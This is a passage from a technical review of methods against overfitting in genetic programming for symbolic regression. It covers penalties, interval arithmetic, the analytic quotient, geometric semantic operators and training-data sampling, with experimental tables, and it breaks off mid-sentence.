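Zhang and colleagues compared the Jensen gap with seven other penalties on 58 real data sets. In each of 30 runs per data set, the system normally trained on 100 randomly chosen records and was tested on the rest. Each method evolved 200 candidates of at most ten trees for 100 generations. In each generation, the system merged parents and children and kept the best 200, using two-objective selection on error and penalty. The penalty did not affect the choice of parents.

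The unpenalised baseline, labelled standard GP in the paper, is better protected against overfitting than standard GP in most of the literature. Its fitness is the leave-one-out error, in which the regression predicts each training record from weights fitted to the others. This guards against overfitted weights but not against overfitting in the search for features, because evolution selects the features using all the records.

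The table shows the number of data sets on which each penalty's test R² was significantly better, similar or significantly worse, compared first with the baseline and then with parsimony pressure.

| Penalty | Against the baseline | Against parsimony pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Vicinal Jensen gap | 36 / 17 / 5 | 29 / 27 / 2 |
| Error on blended points | 33 / 18 / 7 | 26 / 26 / 6 |
| Tree size (parsimony pressure) | 23 / 26 / 9 | – |
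| Size and Tikhonov combined | 19 / 23 / 16 | 5 / 34 / 19 |
| Input/output distance correlation | 20 / 15 / 23 | 10 / 26 / 22 |
| Correlation of errors with variables | 14 / 25 / 19 | 6 / 28 / 24 |
| Rademacher complexity | 13 / 14 / 31 | 6 / 16 / 36 |
| Tikhonov (zero-order) | 9 / 22 / 27 | 1 / 27 / 30 |

The significance level was 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one significant difference in each comparison. The Jensen gap's advantage over parsimony pressure is therefore real in this setting, though the two performed similarly on almost half of the data sets.

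Penalising erratic predictions did not generally work better than penalising size. Input/output distance correlation, Rademacher complexity and Tikhonov regularisation all measure a model's behaviour, and all three did worse than a simple count of nodes, probably because they also penalise useful fitting. The zero-order Tikhonov penalty is lowest for a model whose outputs are all near zero. Rademacher complexity is lowest for features that cannot fit anything, and on all 58 data sets the models evolved under it fitted the training data worse than the baseline did. The Jensen gap, by contrast, does not penalise straight-line relations.

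The baseline fitted the training data better than the Jensen-gap method on 56 of the 58 data sets, which confirms that the baseline overfitted. The Jensen-gap method also reduced the median model size from 55.25 nodes to 20, although it does not count nodes.

On one of the data sets, which contains hourly concentrations of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in Oslo, an example model from the baseline had a training R² of 0.82 and a test R² of 0.36. One evolved with the Jensen gap had a training R² of 0.74 and a test R² of 0.46. The baseline model contained a squared cosine of the traffic volume, but there is no reason why pollution should rise and fall in waves as the number of cars increases. In the other model, predicted NO₂ simply increased with traffic.

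Across all runs on the Oslo data, however, GP with the Jensen gap penalty had a median test R² of 0.45. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached 0.48, and elastic net, a penalised linear regression on the original variables, reached 0.46. So the penalty removed a flaw in GP, but GP still had no advantage over much simpler methods on these data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on noisier targets using the 36 data sets with fewer than 2,000 records. They trained on 80% of each and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the training targets. The Jensen gap penalty gave better test results than the baseline on 31 data sets, similar results on 3 and worse ones on 2. Compared with parsimony pressure, it did better on 24, similarly on 9 and worse on 3.

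The method is slow because it evaluates each candidate on ten sets of blended points. Runs took 1,041 seconds on average, against 250 with parsimony pressure. When every method had 1,000 seconds, the Jensen gap still gave better results than parsimony pressure on 34 data sets and worse results on 4. A faster version stops evaluating a candidate once its penalty is too high for it to become the best model. This cut the average time from 1,058 to 381 seconds, but gave worse test results than the full version on 11 data sets and better ones on 4.

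### Doubts about the comparison

The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the winning method, and some details favour that method. Its algorithm adapted τ to the noise in each data set, while the rival penalties were not adjusted this way. The rivals also used a different rule to choose the final model, picking the one with the lowest sum of rescaled error and rescaled penalty. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how strongly each method applied its penalty.

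The Jensen gap did better than the finite difference on 15 data sets and worse on 5, but the finite difference used random steps with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a separate test of smaller steps, a standard deviation of 0.1 did better than 0.25 on 30 data sets and worse on only 5. A value of 0.5 is probably worse still, so a well-tuned finite difference might have matched the Jensen gap.

Sharpness was not among the methods compared either. In separate experiments on 58 data sets from the same collection, it was better than an unpenalised baseline on 36, similar on 16 and worse on 6. Against parsimony pressure, the counts were 32, 23 and 3. These figures are too close to those for the Jensen gap to favour either method. On the 36 data sets with noisy targets, sharpness was better than parsimony pressure on 21 and worse on none. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and nobody outside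 the group has confirmed either result.

When the finished model makes a prediction, the sharpness method replaces each subtree's output with the nearest value that subtree produced during training. Adding this step raised the test R² by more than 0.01 on 14 data sets and lowered it by more than 0.01 on 6. The study also limited every method's predictions to the range of the training targets, which helped sharpness significantly on 7 data sets and harmed it on none.

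The 58 data sets are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Two have identical median scores to six decimals for all eight listed methods, so they are probably the same data under two names. Elastic net's median test R² was at least as high as that of GP with the Jensen gap on at least a dozen data sets. Many of the relations may be close to linear, at least as far as 100 records can show, and the Jensen gap favours such relations. It might do worse on data from a strongly oscillating process.

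### Why Rademacher complexity and VC dimension did well earlier

The poor result for Rademacher complexity conflicts with the good results Chen, Xue and Zhang had reported for it. Bias against a rival method is an unlikely explanation, because all three also co-wrote the sharpness and Jensen-gap papers.

However, the methods differed. The original work measured how well a formula's existing outputs correlate with random labels. The sharpness paper, which also found Rademacher complexity weak, multiplied the training targets by random signs and refitted the linear regression to them. It therefore measured how well the features could fit scrambled data, which is a much harsher test for a model with several features.

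The rule for choosing the final model had changed too. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression*, earlier work often chose the most accurate model on the Pareto front, while the new experiments chose a compromise between error and complexity. If a penalty already causes underfitting, choosing a compromise makes the underfitting worse. The compromise rule probably helped parsimony pressure, though, because the model with the lowest training error can still be very complex.

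The comparison also depends on the kind of GP. A small tree may be too simple to fit the data on its own, but in feature construction several small trees can complement one another in a linear regression. Parsimony pressure therefore does less harm there than in ordinary symbolic regression, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

The 58-data-set comparisons did not include structural risk minimisation. Recent results are favourable but narrow. *Multi-objective structural risk minimization* (2025) applied it to battery models, using GP with several trees per model, and reports about 30% less estimation error and over 75% less model complexity than existing methods. These results may not carry over to 100 noisy records, which are very different from battery data from standard test cycles.

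### Ordinary symbolic regression

The evidence that penalising erratic behaviour improves predictions is weaker for GP with a single tree. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Genetic Programming* (Bakurov, Haut and Banzhaf, 2024) tested two simple versions of sharpness in this setting, one that disturbs a tree's inputs and one that disturbs its outputs. The trees became much smaller and contained less redundant code. Generalisation on real data did not get worse, but the paper's summary does not report an improvement.

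Sambo and colleagues tried using the time a computer needs to evaluate a formula, a measure between size and behaviour. A sine takes longer to compute than a sum, so evaluation time reflects which functions a formula contains as well as how many. Their system evaluates many formulas at once and lets each one compete for a place in the population as soon as its evaluation finishes. Fast formulas therefore get more chances to reproduce, although selection still depends only on accuracy.

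On six difficult problems, the race between formulas gave lower test errors than both standard GP and GP with strong size control. The size control produced the simplest formulas but lost accuracy. Results also improved when Sambo and colleagues used four standard size-control techniques to limit evaluation time instead of size, but the race remained the most accurate.

The race may have helped for reasons other than reducing overfitting, since its formulas also fitted the training data better than those of the other two methods. A computer also takes about as long to evaluate sin(9x) as sin(2x), so evaluation time doesn't capture the difference between them that led researchers to look beyond size.

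## Can the choice of functions and genetic operators prevent overfitting?

Penalties on size or erratic behaviour act on trees that GP has already built. Another approach is to change which trees GP can build, by giving it different functions or different ways of making children. The choice of functions matters because a single badly placed division can ruin a formula that fits the training data well.

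### A pole between two training points

In the example with eleven noisy points, the true relation is y = x, and the noise is −0.1 at x = 0.5 and +0.1 at x = 0.6. The formula

x + 0.005 / (x − 0.55)

passes exactly through both of these points. Its mean squared error on the training data is 0.0093, against 0.0100 for the true formula, so it wins a tournament between the two. But it has a pole at 0.55, which means that its output grows without limit as x approaches that value. At x = 0.551 it predicts 5.55, and at x = 0.5501 it predicts 50.55. Its expected squared error on new points between 0 and 1 is infinite.

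A small test set can easily miss this. The term with the division exceeds 1 in absolute value only within 0.005 of the pole, so ten random test points have a 90% chance of all falling elsewhere.

Protected division does not help, because it acts only when the divisor is exactly zero, which in this formula happens only at x = 0.55. Some systems also protect against divisors smaller than 0.001, but that still lets the extra term reach 5, which is 50 times the size of the noise.

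### Computing bounds before fitness

Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, replaced protected operators with interval arithmetic, which works out the range of values a formula can take from the ranges of its inputs, starting at the leaves of the tree and moving up. In the eleven-point example, x lies in [0, 1], so x − 0.55 lies in [−0.55, 0.45]. This interval contains zero, so 0.005/(x − 0.55) has no finite bounds, and the system gives the tree the worst possible fitness without running it on the data.

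For the similar formula x + 0.005/(x + 0.55), the divisor lies in [0.55, 1.55], the quotient in [0.0032, 0.0091] and the whole formula in [0.0032, 1.0091]. All the bounds are finite, so the tree stays in the population.

Interval arithmetic always gives valid bounds, but they can be much too wide because it treats each occurrence of x as if it varied independently. If x lies in [−1, 1], it gives x − x the interval [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) gives a more harmful example. With x in [−2, 2], the method places x·x in [−4, 4] and 1 + x·x in [−3, 5]. The second interval contains 0, so the method rejects 1/(1 + x·x), even though this function has no pole. A separate squaring function solves this because its bounds exclude negative values.

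Affine arithmetic refines interval arithmetic by keeping track of such dependencies. It represents an x between −1 and 1 as 0 + ε, where ε stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1, and uses the same symbol wherever x appears. Then x − x becomes ε − ε, which is exactly 0. Affine arithmetic can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic for products, so Pennachin and colleagues computed both and kept the tighter ones.

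Tighter bounds allowed Pennachin and colleagues to also reject trees whose output could leave the range of the training targets, extended by half its width on each side. In the eleven-point example, the permitted range would be −0.55 to 1.65. This rules out the degree-ten polynomial, which reaches −2.9 near x = 0.03. Interval arithmetic alone would accept that polynomial because its bounds are finite. The test doesn't rule out x + 0.1 cos(10πx), whose output stays between −0.1 and 1.1. Bounds on the output therefore guard against extreme predictions but not against a formula that follows the noise closely.

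The bounds also hold only for the input ranges that the user supplies, usually those of the training data. A formula containing 1/(x − 1.2) passes the check if x never exceeds 1 in training, but predicts badly if a new input is close to 1.2.

### Fifteen problems, with and without bounds

Keijzer reported that interval arithmetic and linear scaling, which rescales each tree's output before scoring it, gave much better predictions on 15 regression problems. Pennachin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same problems, running each method 150 times per problem. The table shows the five two-input problems with only 20 training points. Training error is a percentage of the standard deviation of the targets, so a formula that always predicts the average scores 100. The last three columns give the percentage of runs whose final formula had a test error above 100.

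| Target | Training error: protected | Interval | Affine with output limits | Failed runs: protected | Interval | Affine with output limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 15 | 16 | 16 | 83% | 11% | 0% |
| x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y | 6 | 4 | 4 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 49 | 36 | 53 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 68 | 22 | 30 | 84% | 10% | 0% |
| x³/5 + y³/2 − y − x | 28 | 17 | 17 | 73% | 8% | 1% |

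Over all 15 problems, 42% of the runs with protected operators failed in this sense, compared with 4% for interval arithmetic and fewer than 1% for affine arithmetic with output limits. On the first problem, the share of failed runs fell from 83% to 11% and then to 0%, although all three methods fitted the training data about equally well, so a looser fit cannot explain the improvement there.

The interval and affine versions also used linear scaling, so the table does not isolate the effect of the bounds. Pennachin and colleagues found that neither scaling nor bounds gave reliable results alone. The output limits sometimes increased the training error, as on 0.3x sin(2πx) between −2 and 2, where it rose from 48 to 72.

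Better tuning of constants may make poles more dangerous. On one problem, Keijzer's runs without interval arithmetic overfitted severely 98% of the time, while the runs by Pennachin and colleagues did so at most 7% of the time. Pennachin and colleagues suspect that Keijzer's system, which had a mutation for making small changes to constants, was better at placing a pole exactly between two training points.

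*Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (2017) isolates the effect of interval arithmetic more clearly by comparing it with both protected and unprotected operators. Training error fell faster without interval arithmetic, but the formulas evolved with it predicted held-out data better. Rejected children caused part of the slowdown, and operators that check the intervals before changing a tree can avoid many of these rejections.

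Interval arithmetic can also bound the slopes of a formula. This lets a user require, for example, that the output never falls when a certain input rises. On 19 synthetic and four real problems, GP with such constraints found formulas that obeyed them, but these formulas had higher errors than those from unconstrained GP on both the training and the test data.

### Division without poles

The analytic quotient, which Ni, Drieberg and Rockett proposed in 2013, avoids poles by replacing a/b with

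a / √(1 + b²)

The divisor is never less than 1, so the result is never larger in size than a. In the formula with the pole at 0.55, the extra term becomes 0.005/√(1 + (x − 0.55)²), which stays between 0.0044 and 0.005.

The disadvantage of the analytic quotient is that it differs from division. It gives 0.0995 for 1 divided by 10, which is close, but 0.71 for 1 divided by 1. For 1 divided by −10 it gives +0.0995, because squaring b removes its sign. If a physical law contains a true quotient, genetic programming therefore has to build the quotient indirectly or approximate it.

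Experiments published in 2021 compared function sets on 43 regression problems, using very large test sets that were likely to reveal even a narrow pole. Protected division and protected exponentiation both made generalisation worse, even when a moderately large validation set was used to choose the final model, perhaps because such a set can miss a pole as the ten test points above did. The analytic quotient and the sine performed about equally well on average, and using both improved the fit to the training data and to new data. These results held for standard tree-based GP and for grammatical evolution, a variant that builds programs from the rules of a grammar.

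The good result for the sine is surprising, since sines and cosines let GP follow the noise with an expression as short as x + 0.1 cos(10πx), which has eight nodes. Removing them from the function set would rule out that expression, but it would also make any real oscillation hard to fit, and a long polynomial can follow the noise too.

Other experiments, which split GP's error into bias and variance, favoured larger and more varied function sets in general. GP easily eliminated unhelpful functions, while a suitable one could improve results greatly. The bound of Nomura and colleagues gives only a weak argument against larger sets. In their count of tree structures, doubling the number of functions from seven to 14 raises the contribution of each node from 5.0 to 5.7 nats, so the structure term rises by about 7%. The number of functions probably matters less than what they do.

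### Linear scaling

Keijzer's other change was to fit the best straight line between a tree's outputs and the targets before computing its error. If pᵢ is the tree's output at training point i, tᵢ is the target, and p̄ and t̄ are the averages, the scaled prediction is a + b·pᵢ with

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

a = t̄ − b·p̄

Suppose the true relation is 3x² + 10, the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and a tree computes x². Its outputs are 0, 1 and 4, while the targets are 10, 13 and 22. Without scaling, the tree has a mean squared error of about 189, compared with 26 for the constant 15. The formulas give b = 3 and a = 10, so the scaled tree has no error. GP then only needs to find the right shape, since the formulas supply the two constants.

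Scaling can never raise the squared error on the training data, because a = 0 and b = 1 would leave the tree unchanged, but it may raise the error on new data. *On improving generalisation in genetic programming* (Costelloe and Ryan, 2009) critically examines several well-known improvements to GP and finds that better training performance is "only half of the battle".

Nadizar, Garrow and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Geometric Semantic GP with Linear Scaling*, tested scaling on six real data sets, with 30 random splits of each. Scaling reduced training error on all six. It also reduced test error on three, which concern house prices, concrete strength and Parkinson's disease and have between 506 and 5,875 records. It made overfitting worse on the other three, which are drug data sets with 131 to 260 molecules and 247 to 627 variables. Each of these has more variables than training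 records. The pattern was the same in standard GP and in the geometric semantic variant described below.

This is roughly the expected result if scaling makes the search more effective. Given enough data, a more effective search finds a better formula, but with 92 training molecules and 627 variables it finds more ways to fit the noise.

### Operators that control the outputs

Ordinary crossover and mutation rearrange parts of trees without regard to what the trees compute. Replacing one leaf can leave every prediction unchanged or alter all of them completely. Geometric semantic GP, which Alberto Moraglio, Krzysztof Krawiec and Colin Johnson introduced in 2012, uses operators with a known effect on a program's semantics, meaning its list of outputs on the training inputs. For parents T₁ and T₂, geometric semantic crossover produces

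T₁ · R + (1 − R) · T₂

where R is a random function with outputs between 0 and 1, or simply a random constant in that range. The child's prediction at any input lies between those of its parents. For example, if the parents predict 4 and 10 and R is 0.5, the child predicts 7.

If R is a constant, the child's squared error cannot exceed that of the worse parent, on the training data or on new data. With a random function this no longer holds. Suppose one parent is wrong by 1 only at the first of two points, and the other is wrong by 1 only at the second. If R gives full weight to the parent that is wrong at each point, the child is wrong by 1 at both.

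Geometric semantic mutation adds a small random change to a parent T:

T + m · (R₁ − R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are random trees and m is the mutation step. Because these operators act directly on a program's outputs, the training error has no local optima. If a program does not yet fit the data perfectly, some change will reduce its error.

Geometric operators make the search easier, but they do not protect against overfitting. On noisy data, the single optimum is a program that reproduces the noise, so these operators remove the accidental protection that a weaker search can give.

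The programs also grow quickly, since each child contains its parents in full. If R has ten nodes, a crossover child has 25 more nodes than its two parents combined. From ten-node parents, 20 generations of crossover alone would produce trees of about 37 million nodes. Each mutation with two ten-node random trees adds only 24 nodes. Implementations store each program's outputs and references to its parents instead of the whole tree, which makes runs fast, but the resulting formula is too large to read.

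### A small change to mutation

Early tests on drug data showed surprisingly good predictions on new molecules, which researchers attributed to the geometric operators. Gonçalves instead traced the result to the program used in those tests, which passed the outputs of R₁ and R₂ through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), limiting them to between 0 and 1. The original definition of mutation has no such limit.

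The difference between bounded and unbounded mutation matters most for unusual inputs. Suppose R₁ is x₁/x₂, with outputs between 0 and 2 on the training data, but a new molecule has an x₂ so small that the quotient is 1,000. With a step of 0.1, unbounded mutation shifts the prediction for that molecule by about 100. Bounded mutation cannot shift the prediction for any molecule by more than 0.1.

Gonçalves compared bounded and unbounded mutation on bioavailability, toxicity and protein binding (the share of a drug that attaches to proteins in the blood), using 100 programs, 500 generations and mutation steps from 0.01 to 100. Unbounded mutation generally overfitted, even with a step of 0.1, while bounded mutation generalised well even with a step of 100. Replacing the logistic function with a sine or a simple cut-off at 0 and 1 gave similar test errors, so the benefit seems to come from the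 limit itself.

In the main comparison, which used steps of 1 or 10 depending on the data set, the bounded version had significantly lower test error than both the unbounded version and standard GP on all three problems. The unbounded version fitted the training data best but sometimes produced extremely large test errors.

Leaving out crossover made no significant difference to the test error with either kind of mutation, and usually fewer than 5% of crossovers produced a new best program. A system that uses only mutation therefore avoids exponential growth with no apparent disadvantage.

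All three problems come from the same small family of drug data. On the doubtful bioavailability data, a method could look good by predicting values close to the average. Results on larger data sets suggest that bounded mutation is also slow to learn. In the experiments of Nadizar and colleagues, linear scaling gave the first generation a lower error than geometric semantic GP without scaling reached after 500 generations.

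### Faster learning through local search

Mutation with local search speeds up learning by choosing the size of each change with a regression. In place of a fixed step, it computes

α₀ + α₁ · T + α₂ · (R₁ − R₂)

and picks the three coefficients that minimise the squared error on the training data. The random trees are still bounded, but α₂ can be any number, so there is no longer a fixed limit on how far one mutation can move a prediction. That probably explains part of what follows.

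*Local Search, Semantics, and Genetic Programming* (Anselmi, Castelli and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 versions of geometric semantic GP on seven data sets, with 100 runs of each. On the three data sets with more than 1,000 records, unrestricted local search gave the best test results and the version without local search gave the worst. On the four with fewer than 360 records, unrestricted local search overfitted. It had the worst test results on three of these, but on the fourth, the protein-binding data, it did better than the version without local search.

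They tried three remedies:

- Some versions used local search only in the first ten generations and ordinary geometric mutation afterwards. This usually worked, but could still lead to strong overfitting on the toxicity data.
- Others replaced the ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. This slowed overfitting but did not always stop it.
- In the adaptive version, the regression used 90% of the training records, and the system accepted the result only if it lowered the error on the other 10%. When it rejected many results, it tried local search less often. This was the most consistent remedy.

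Most versions with a remedy predicted better than geometric semantic GP without local search, though on the larger data sets they improved less than the unrestricted version did. Anselmi and colleagues conclude that using some remedy matters more than which one is used.

Semantics can also guide selection instead of mutation. Englert (2017), in *On the Use of Semantic Awareness to Limit Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, collected programs that had overfitted and used the distance from them as an additional objective, so that selection would favour programs with different outputs. Neither this method nor its extensions improved generalisation. The semantics did seem to contain enough information to distinguish overfitting programs from others, so the problem may be how selection used it.

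### Mutation learned by a neural network

Recent work replaces hand-written operators with trained ones. In *TSGP-2*, Anthes, Geiger and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose a child for a given parent. They ran standard GP on hundreds of artificial problems, saved every program it generated, and paired each program with the three whose outputs were most similar. They trained the network on ten million of these pairs. Given a parent and a desired distance from the parent's outputs, the network writes a new program with similar outputs. Unlike geometric mutation, it doesn't have to include the whole parent in the child. The original version, TSGP, learned only from searches for linear relations, while TSGP-2 also learned from non-linear ones.

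Anthes and colleagues compared TSGP and TSGP-2 with standard GP on 16 physics formulas and 13 real data sets, with 30 runs each and a quarter of the data held out. Each run returned the program with the lowest training error. On the real data, the mean rank by test error was 1.46 for TSGP-2, 1.92 for TSGP and 2.62 for standard GP, where 1 is best. TSGP-2 was significantly better than standard GP on five of the 13. Standard GP had the lowest median error on two data sets about sleep apnoea, but its lead was not significant.

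These results are good evidence that the learned operators lower test error, but not that they reduce overfitting. The operators also fitted the real training data more closely, with a median training error of 0.45 against 0.50 for standard GP (always predicting the average gives an error of 1), so they may simply be better at searching.

The real data sets also left little room for a flexible method to show an advantage. On nine of the 13, a neural network predicted held-out records hardly any better than a linear regression. On one of these nine, with 108 records, the linear regression's R² of 0.76 corresponds to an error of about 0.49, which is lower than the median errors of TSGP-2 (0.59) and standard GP (0.64). Both GP methods also used protected division and protected exponentiation, although the function-set experiments had led to advice against them five years earlier.

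## Does changing the training data between generations or runs help?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the system scored every program on the same training records in every generation, so a formula that copied the noise in generation 10 still benefited from it in generation 100. Changing the records that determine fitness removes this advantage. A system can draw new records for each generation within one run, or it can give several runs different data and combine the formulas they produce.

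### Scoring programs on a random sample

The random sampling technique draws a new random subset of the training records at the start of each generation and scores all programs, including survivors from the previous generation, on that subset only. The subset can be as small as one record. Gathercole and Ross used a method of this kind in 1994, with 10 to 15% of the records, to make runs faster. Other researchers later adopted it to reduce overfitting.

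If the sample changes, a program that fits a few records by accident should do badly once those records are gone. For example, the formula with the pole, x + 0.005/(x − 0.55), beats the true formula x when fitness covers all eleven noisy points, but it is closer to the measured value at only six of them. With one random point per generation, it beats x 55% of the time, and its chance of winning five generations in a row is about 5%. A formula that follows the general trend doesn't need such luck, because it does fairly well on every sample.

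This reasoning fails for a formula that fits the noise at every point. The formula x + 0.1 cos(10πx) has no error at any of the eleven points, so it fits better than x on every possible sample. The formula x + 0.01 cos(10πx) also fits better than x on every sample, because it misses each point by 0.09 instead of 0.10. Sampling therefore does not prevent gradual improvement toward the full cosine formula. With irregular noise, however, a small change to a formula usually improves the fit at some records and worsens it at others, so sampling can work as intended.

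Small samples also make selection less accurate. Suppose two programs have independent, normally distributed errors, and the worse program's errors have three times the standard deviation of the better one's. On one random record, the worse program comes closer to the measured value about 20% of the time. On ten records, it has the lower mean squared error less than 0.1% of the time. A single record is even less reliable in a large tournament. If the better program competes with nine programs of the worse kind on one record, it wins only about 28% of the time. That is still more than the 10% expected by chance, but progress is slow.

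### Early successes

Gonçalves reviews a 2004 experiment by Liu and Khoshgoftaar, who evolved classifiers to predict which modules of a large telecommunications system contained faults. In each generation they used a sample of half the training data. They called a model overfitted if its error rate on another release of the software exceeded its training error rate by more than 5%. On one release, 12 of 15 models overfitted without sampling and none with it. On another, 13 overfitted without sampling and 4 with it, and on a third, none overfitted either way. Sampling could have lowered these counts just by raising the training error, without reducing the error on other releases.

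Gonçalves and Silva (2011), in *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, built a small artificial problem in which any program that fits the training data perfectly must predict new data badly. Random sampling of the training data reduced overfitting significantly when its settings made the sample vary as much as possible from one generation to the next. The most extreme setting, training on a single record that changed every generation, gave the lowest test error.

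In the same year, Langdon's *Minimising Testing in Genetic Programming* reported evolving general solutions from a single changing training case. The test problems included multiplexers, logic functions that use some of their inputs to choose which of the others to output. Such problems suit the technique because they have no noise, so a fully correct program is right on every case and never scores worse than a program that was right by luck.

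### Single records and drug data

In the 2016 thesis, Gonçalves tested sampling on the three drug data sets from the bounded mutation experiments: bioavailability (359 molecules, 241 variables), protein binding (131 molecules, 626 variables) and toxicity (234 molecules, 626 variables). Each run evolved 500 programs for 200 generations on half the molecules and tested the result on the other half. Each method had 30 runs, using the same 30 random splits.

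Samples of 50% or more of the training data led to low training errors but overfitting much like that of standard GP. Samples of 5% (about nine, three and six molecules on the three data sets) and samples of a single molecule avoided most of the overfitting. These two settings had the best median test errors and produced considerably smaller trees, while almost all the others grew trees to the depth limit of 17.

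On the bioavailability data, however, training on a single molecule in each generation made learning slow. *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming with Interleaved Sampling* (Gonçalves and Silva, 2013) therefore combines generations that use all the training records with generations that use one random record. Interleaved sampling alternates between the two. Random interleaved sampling chooses between them by chance in each generation, and the user sets the probability of using a single record.

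The table, based on the thesis, shows whether each method had a significantly lower test error than standard GP. The runs in the last two rows were longer, for a reason explained below.

| Data used for fitness | Bioavailability | Protein binding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random record | no | yes | yes |
| Random 5% of the records | yes | yes | yes |
| One record in 50% of generations, otherwise all | yes | yes | no |
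| One record in 75% of generations, otherwise all | yes | yes | yes |
| The 50% version, 400 generations | yes | no | yes |
| The 75% version, 800 generations | yes | yes | yes |

The proportion of single-record generations strongly affects the results. When at least ten full-data generations followed each single-record generation, results were almost the same as with standard GP. With the proportions reversed, they were almost the same as with single-record sampling. The best settings also depended on details of the system. In the 2013 tests, every random interleaved setting from 25% to 95% had a lower test error than standard GP on the toxicity data, but in the thesis, only settings of 75% and above gave a significant improvement. The thesis used a different mutation operator and corrected its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

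The 75% setting also gave short formulas in the 2013 tests. Their median size was about 50 nodes on the toxicity and protein-binding data and about 150 on the bioavailability data.

Sampling might only delay overfitting, since a run with single-record generations uses far fewer records in total. Gonçalves checked this by running the 50% version for 400 generations and the 75% version for 800, so that each had about 200 generations with the full data, as many as standard GP. Five of the six comparisons with standard GP still favoured sampling. The exception was the 50% version on the protein-binding data, where the longer run predicted considerably worse than the shorter one.

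This is stronger evidence than a smaller gap between training and test error, because the test error fell. But Gonçalves compared the methods at their final generations, when standard GP had long been overfitting, and a shorter standard GP run might have done better. The bioavailability results also come from the doubtful data that Dick and colleagues re-examined.

### Does the sampled record matter?

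Azad, Medernach and Ryan (2014), in *Efficient Approaches to Interleaved Sampling of Training Data for Symbolic Regression*, replaced the single-record generations with generations that used no training data. One version searched at random during these generations, and the other selected for small trees. Both generalised as well as the original interleaved sampling and needed less computing, because they skipped the fitness calculation in half the generations. Selecting for small trees also prevented bloat completely, while training results stayed competitive. In a companion paper, Azad and colleagues found the same pattern on four regression problems with many variables.

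If random search works as well as a random record, interleaving may help because it regularly interrupts selection on the full training error, rather than because of its effect on memorising lineages. The benefit cannot come only from having fewer generations of such selection, since Gonçalves's longer runs had as many as standard GP. Perhaps each interruption breaks up some of the formulas that fit the training data most closely, so that the search has to rebuild them. Neither experiment tested this directly.

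Changing the data also seems to help only if the change is large. Gonçalves describes a 2009 study by Vanneschi and colleagues in which the system divided the training data into five parts, used four to calculate fitness, and swapped one part every five generations. This made no clear difference on two cancer classification problems. Neither did adding random noise to the input variables each time a program used them.

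### Nine methods on six data sets

The most serious evidence against random sampling comes from Žegklitz and Pošík, who ran nine methods 96 times each on six data sets. They used grammatical evolution with 500 programs and 200 generations, training on 70% of the records and testing on the rest. Three of the data sets are artificial classification problems with two input variables. Sphere is an artificial regression problem with 30 variables and a lot of noise. Forest Fires involves predicting the burned area from 517 records. The breast cancer data contain 569 records with 30 measurements each, and are not the set Gagné and colleagues used.

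Four of the methods were standard GP, single-record sampling, random interleaved sampling with a 60% chance of a single record, and a new method that draws samples of random size. In each generation, the new method picks a size, with every size equally likely, then draws that many records, possibly with repeats. On average it uses about half the data. Three more methods each combined one of these kinds of sampling with separate validation data for choosing the final model, and the remaining two used validation data without sampling.

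The table shows the median test error of the four methods that did not use validation data, and the median size of the final formula for two of them. Errors are the share of records misclassified, except for Sphere and Forest Fires, which are regression tasks.

| Data set | Standard GP | Single record | Interleaved, 60% | Random size | Nodes, standard GP | Nodes, single record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
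| Two Spirals | 0.326 | 0.325 | 0.326 | 0.324 | 5 | 3 |
| Cluster in Cluster | 0.055 | 0.319 | 0.286 | 0.099 | 11 | 4 |
| Half-kernel | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.267 | 12 | 3 |
| Sphere | 5.141 | 5.253 | 5.222 | 5.132 | 8 | 8 |
| Forest Fires | 2.134 | 6.980 | 6.986 | 6.376 | 7 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 0.076 | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.193 | 8 | 3 |

Standard GP was the best method or statistically tied with the best on all six data sets. On Cluster in Cluster and Half-kernel, it was significantly better than all eight other methods. On the breast cancer data, single-record sampling misclassified about four times as many test records as standard GP. It also misclassified 31.8% of the training records, so the small gap between its training and test errors came from learning very little. Most of its formulas had only about three nodes.

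Random-size sampling was never significantly worse than the other two kinds, and it was significantly better than both on Cluster in Cluster and breast cancer. Žegklitz and Pošík suggest that it gives the search more varied data. A set of 398 training records allows only 398 single-record samples, but an enormous number of larger ones. Adding validation data to a sampling method helped significantly in only one case, random-size sampling on Forest Fires.

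### Why the results disagree

Two of the six data sets are of little use for comparing the methods. On Two Spirals, every method got about a third of the records wrong. On Sphere, the targets have a standard deviation of about 5.1, calculated from the formula that generated them, and the nine median errors all lie between 5.12 and 5.26. If these are root mean squared errors, no method typically did better than predicting the average target every time. Standard GP's mean error on Sphere was 5.82, with a standard deviation of 6.14, compared with 5.15 and 0.14 for random-size sampling. One failed run with an error of about 65 would explain both of standard GP's figures, so the difference is only slight evidence for sampling.

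The Forest Fires result is also hard to interpret. Standard GP had a median training error of 0.000, but its formulas had only about seven nodes and the only constants in its grammar were 1 and −1. Such formulas should not be able to memorise the burned areas of about 360 fires.

Sampling did clear harm on the remaining problems, the two artificial classification problems and the breast cancer data. In classification, a single record reveals very little about a program, because the program's answer is either right or wrong. All programs that answer correctly tie, including one that gives the same answer for every record. Over 200 generations, a lineage faces at most 200 of these yes-or-no tests, whereas standard GP applies 398 to every program in every generation of the breast cancer runs.

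A rule of thumb from Zoppi, Vanneschi and Giacobini (2022) shows how far below a sensible size a single record may be. They suggest that the number of records in each generation should exceed

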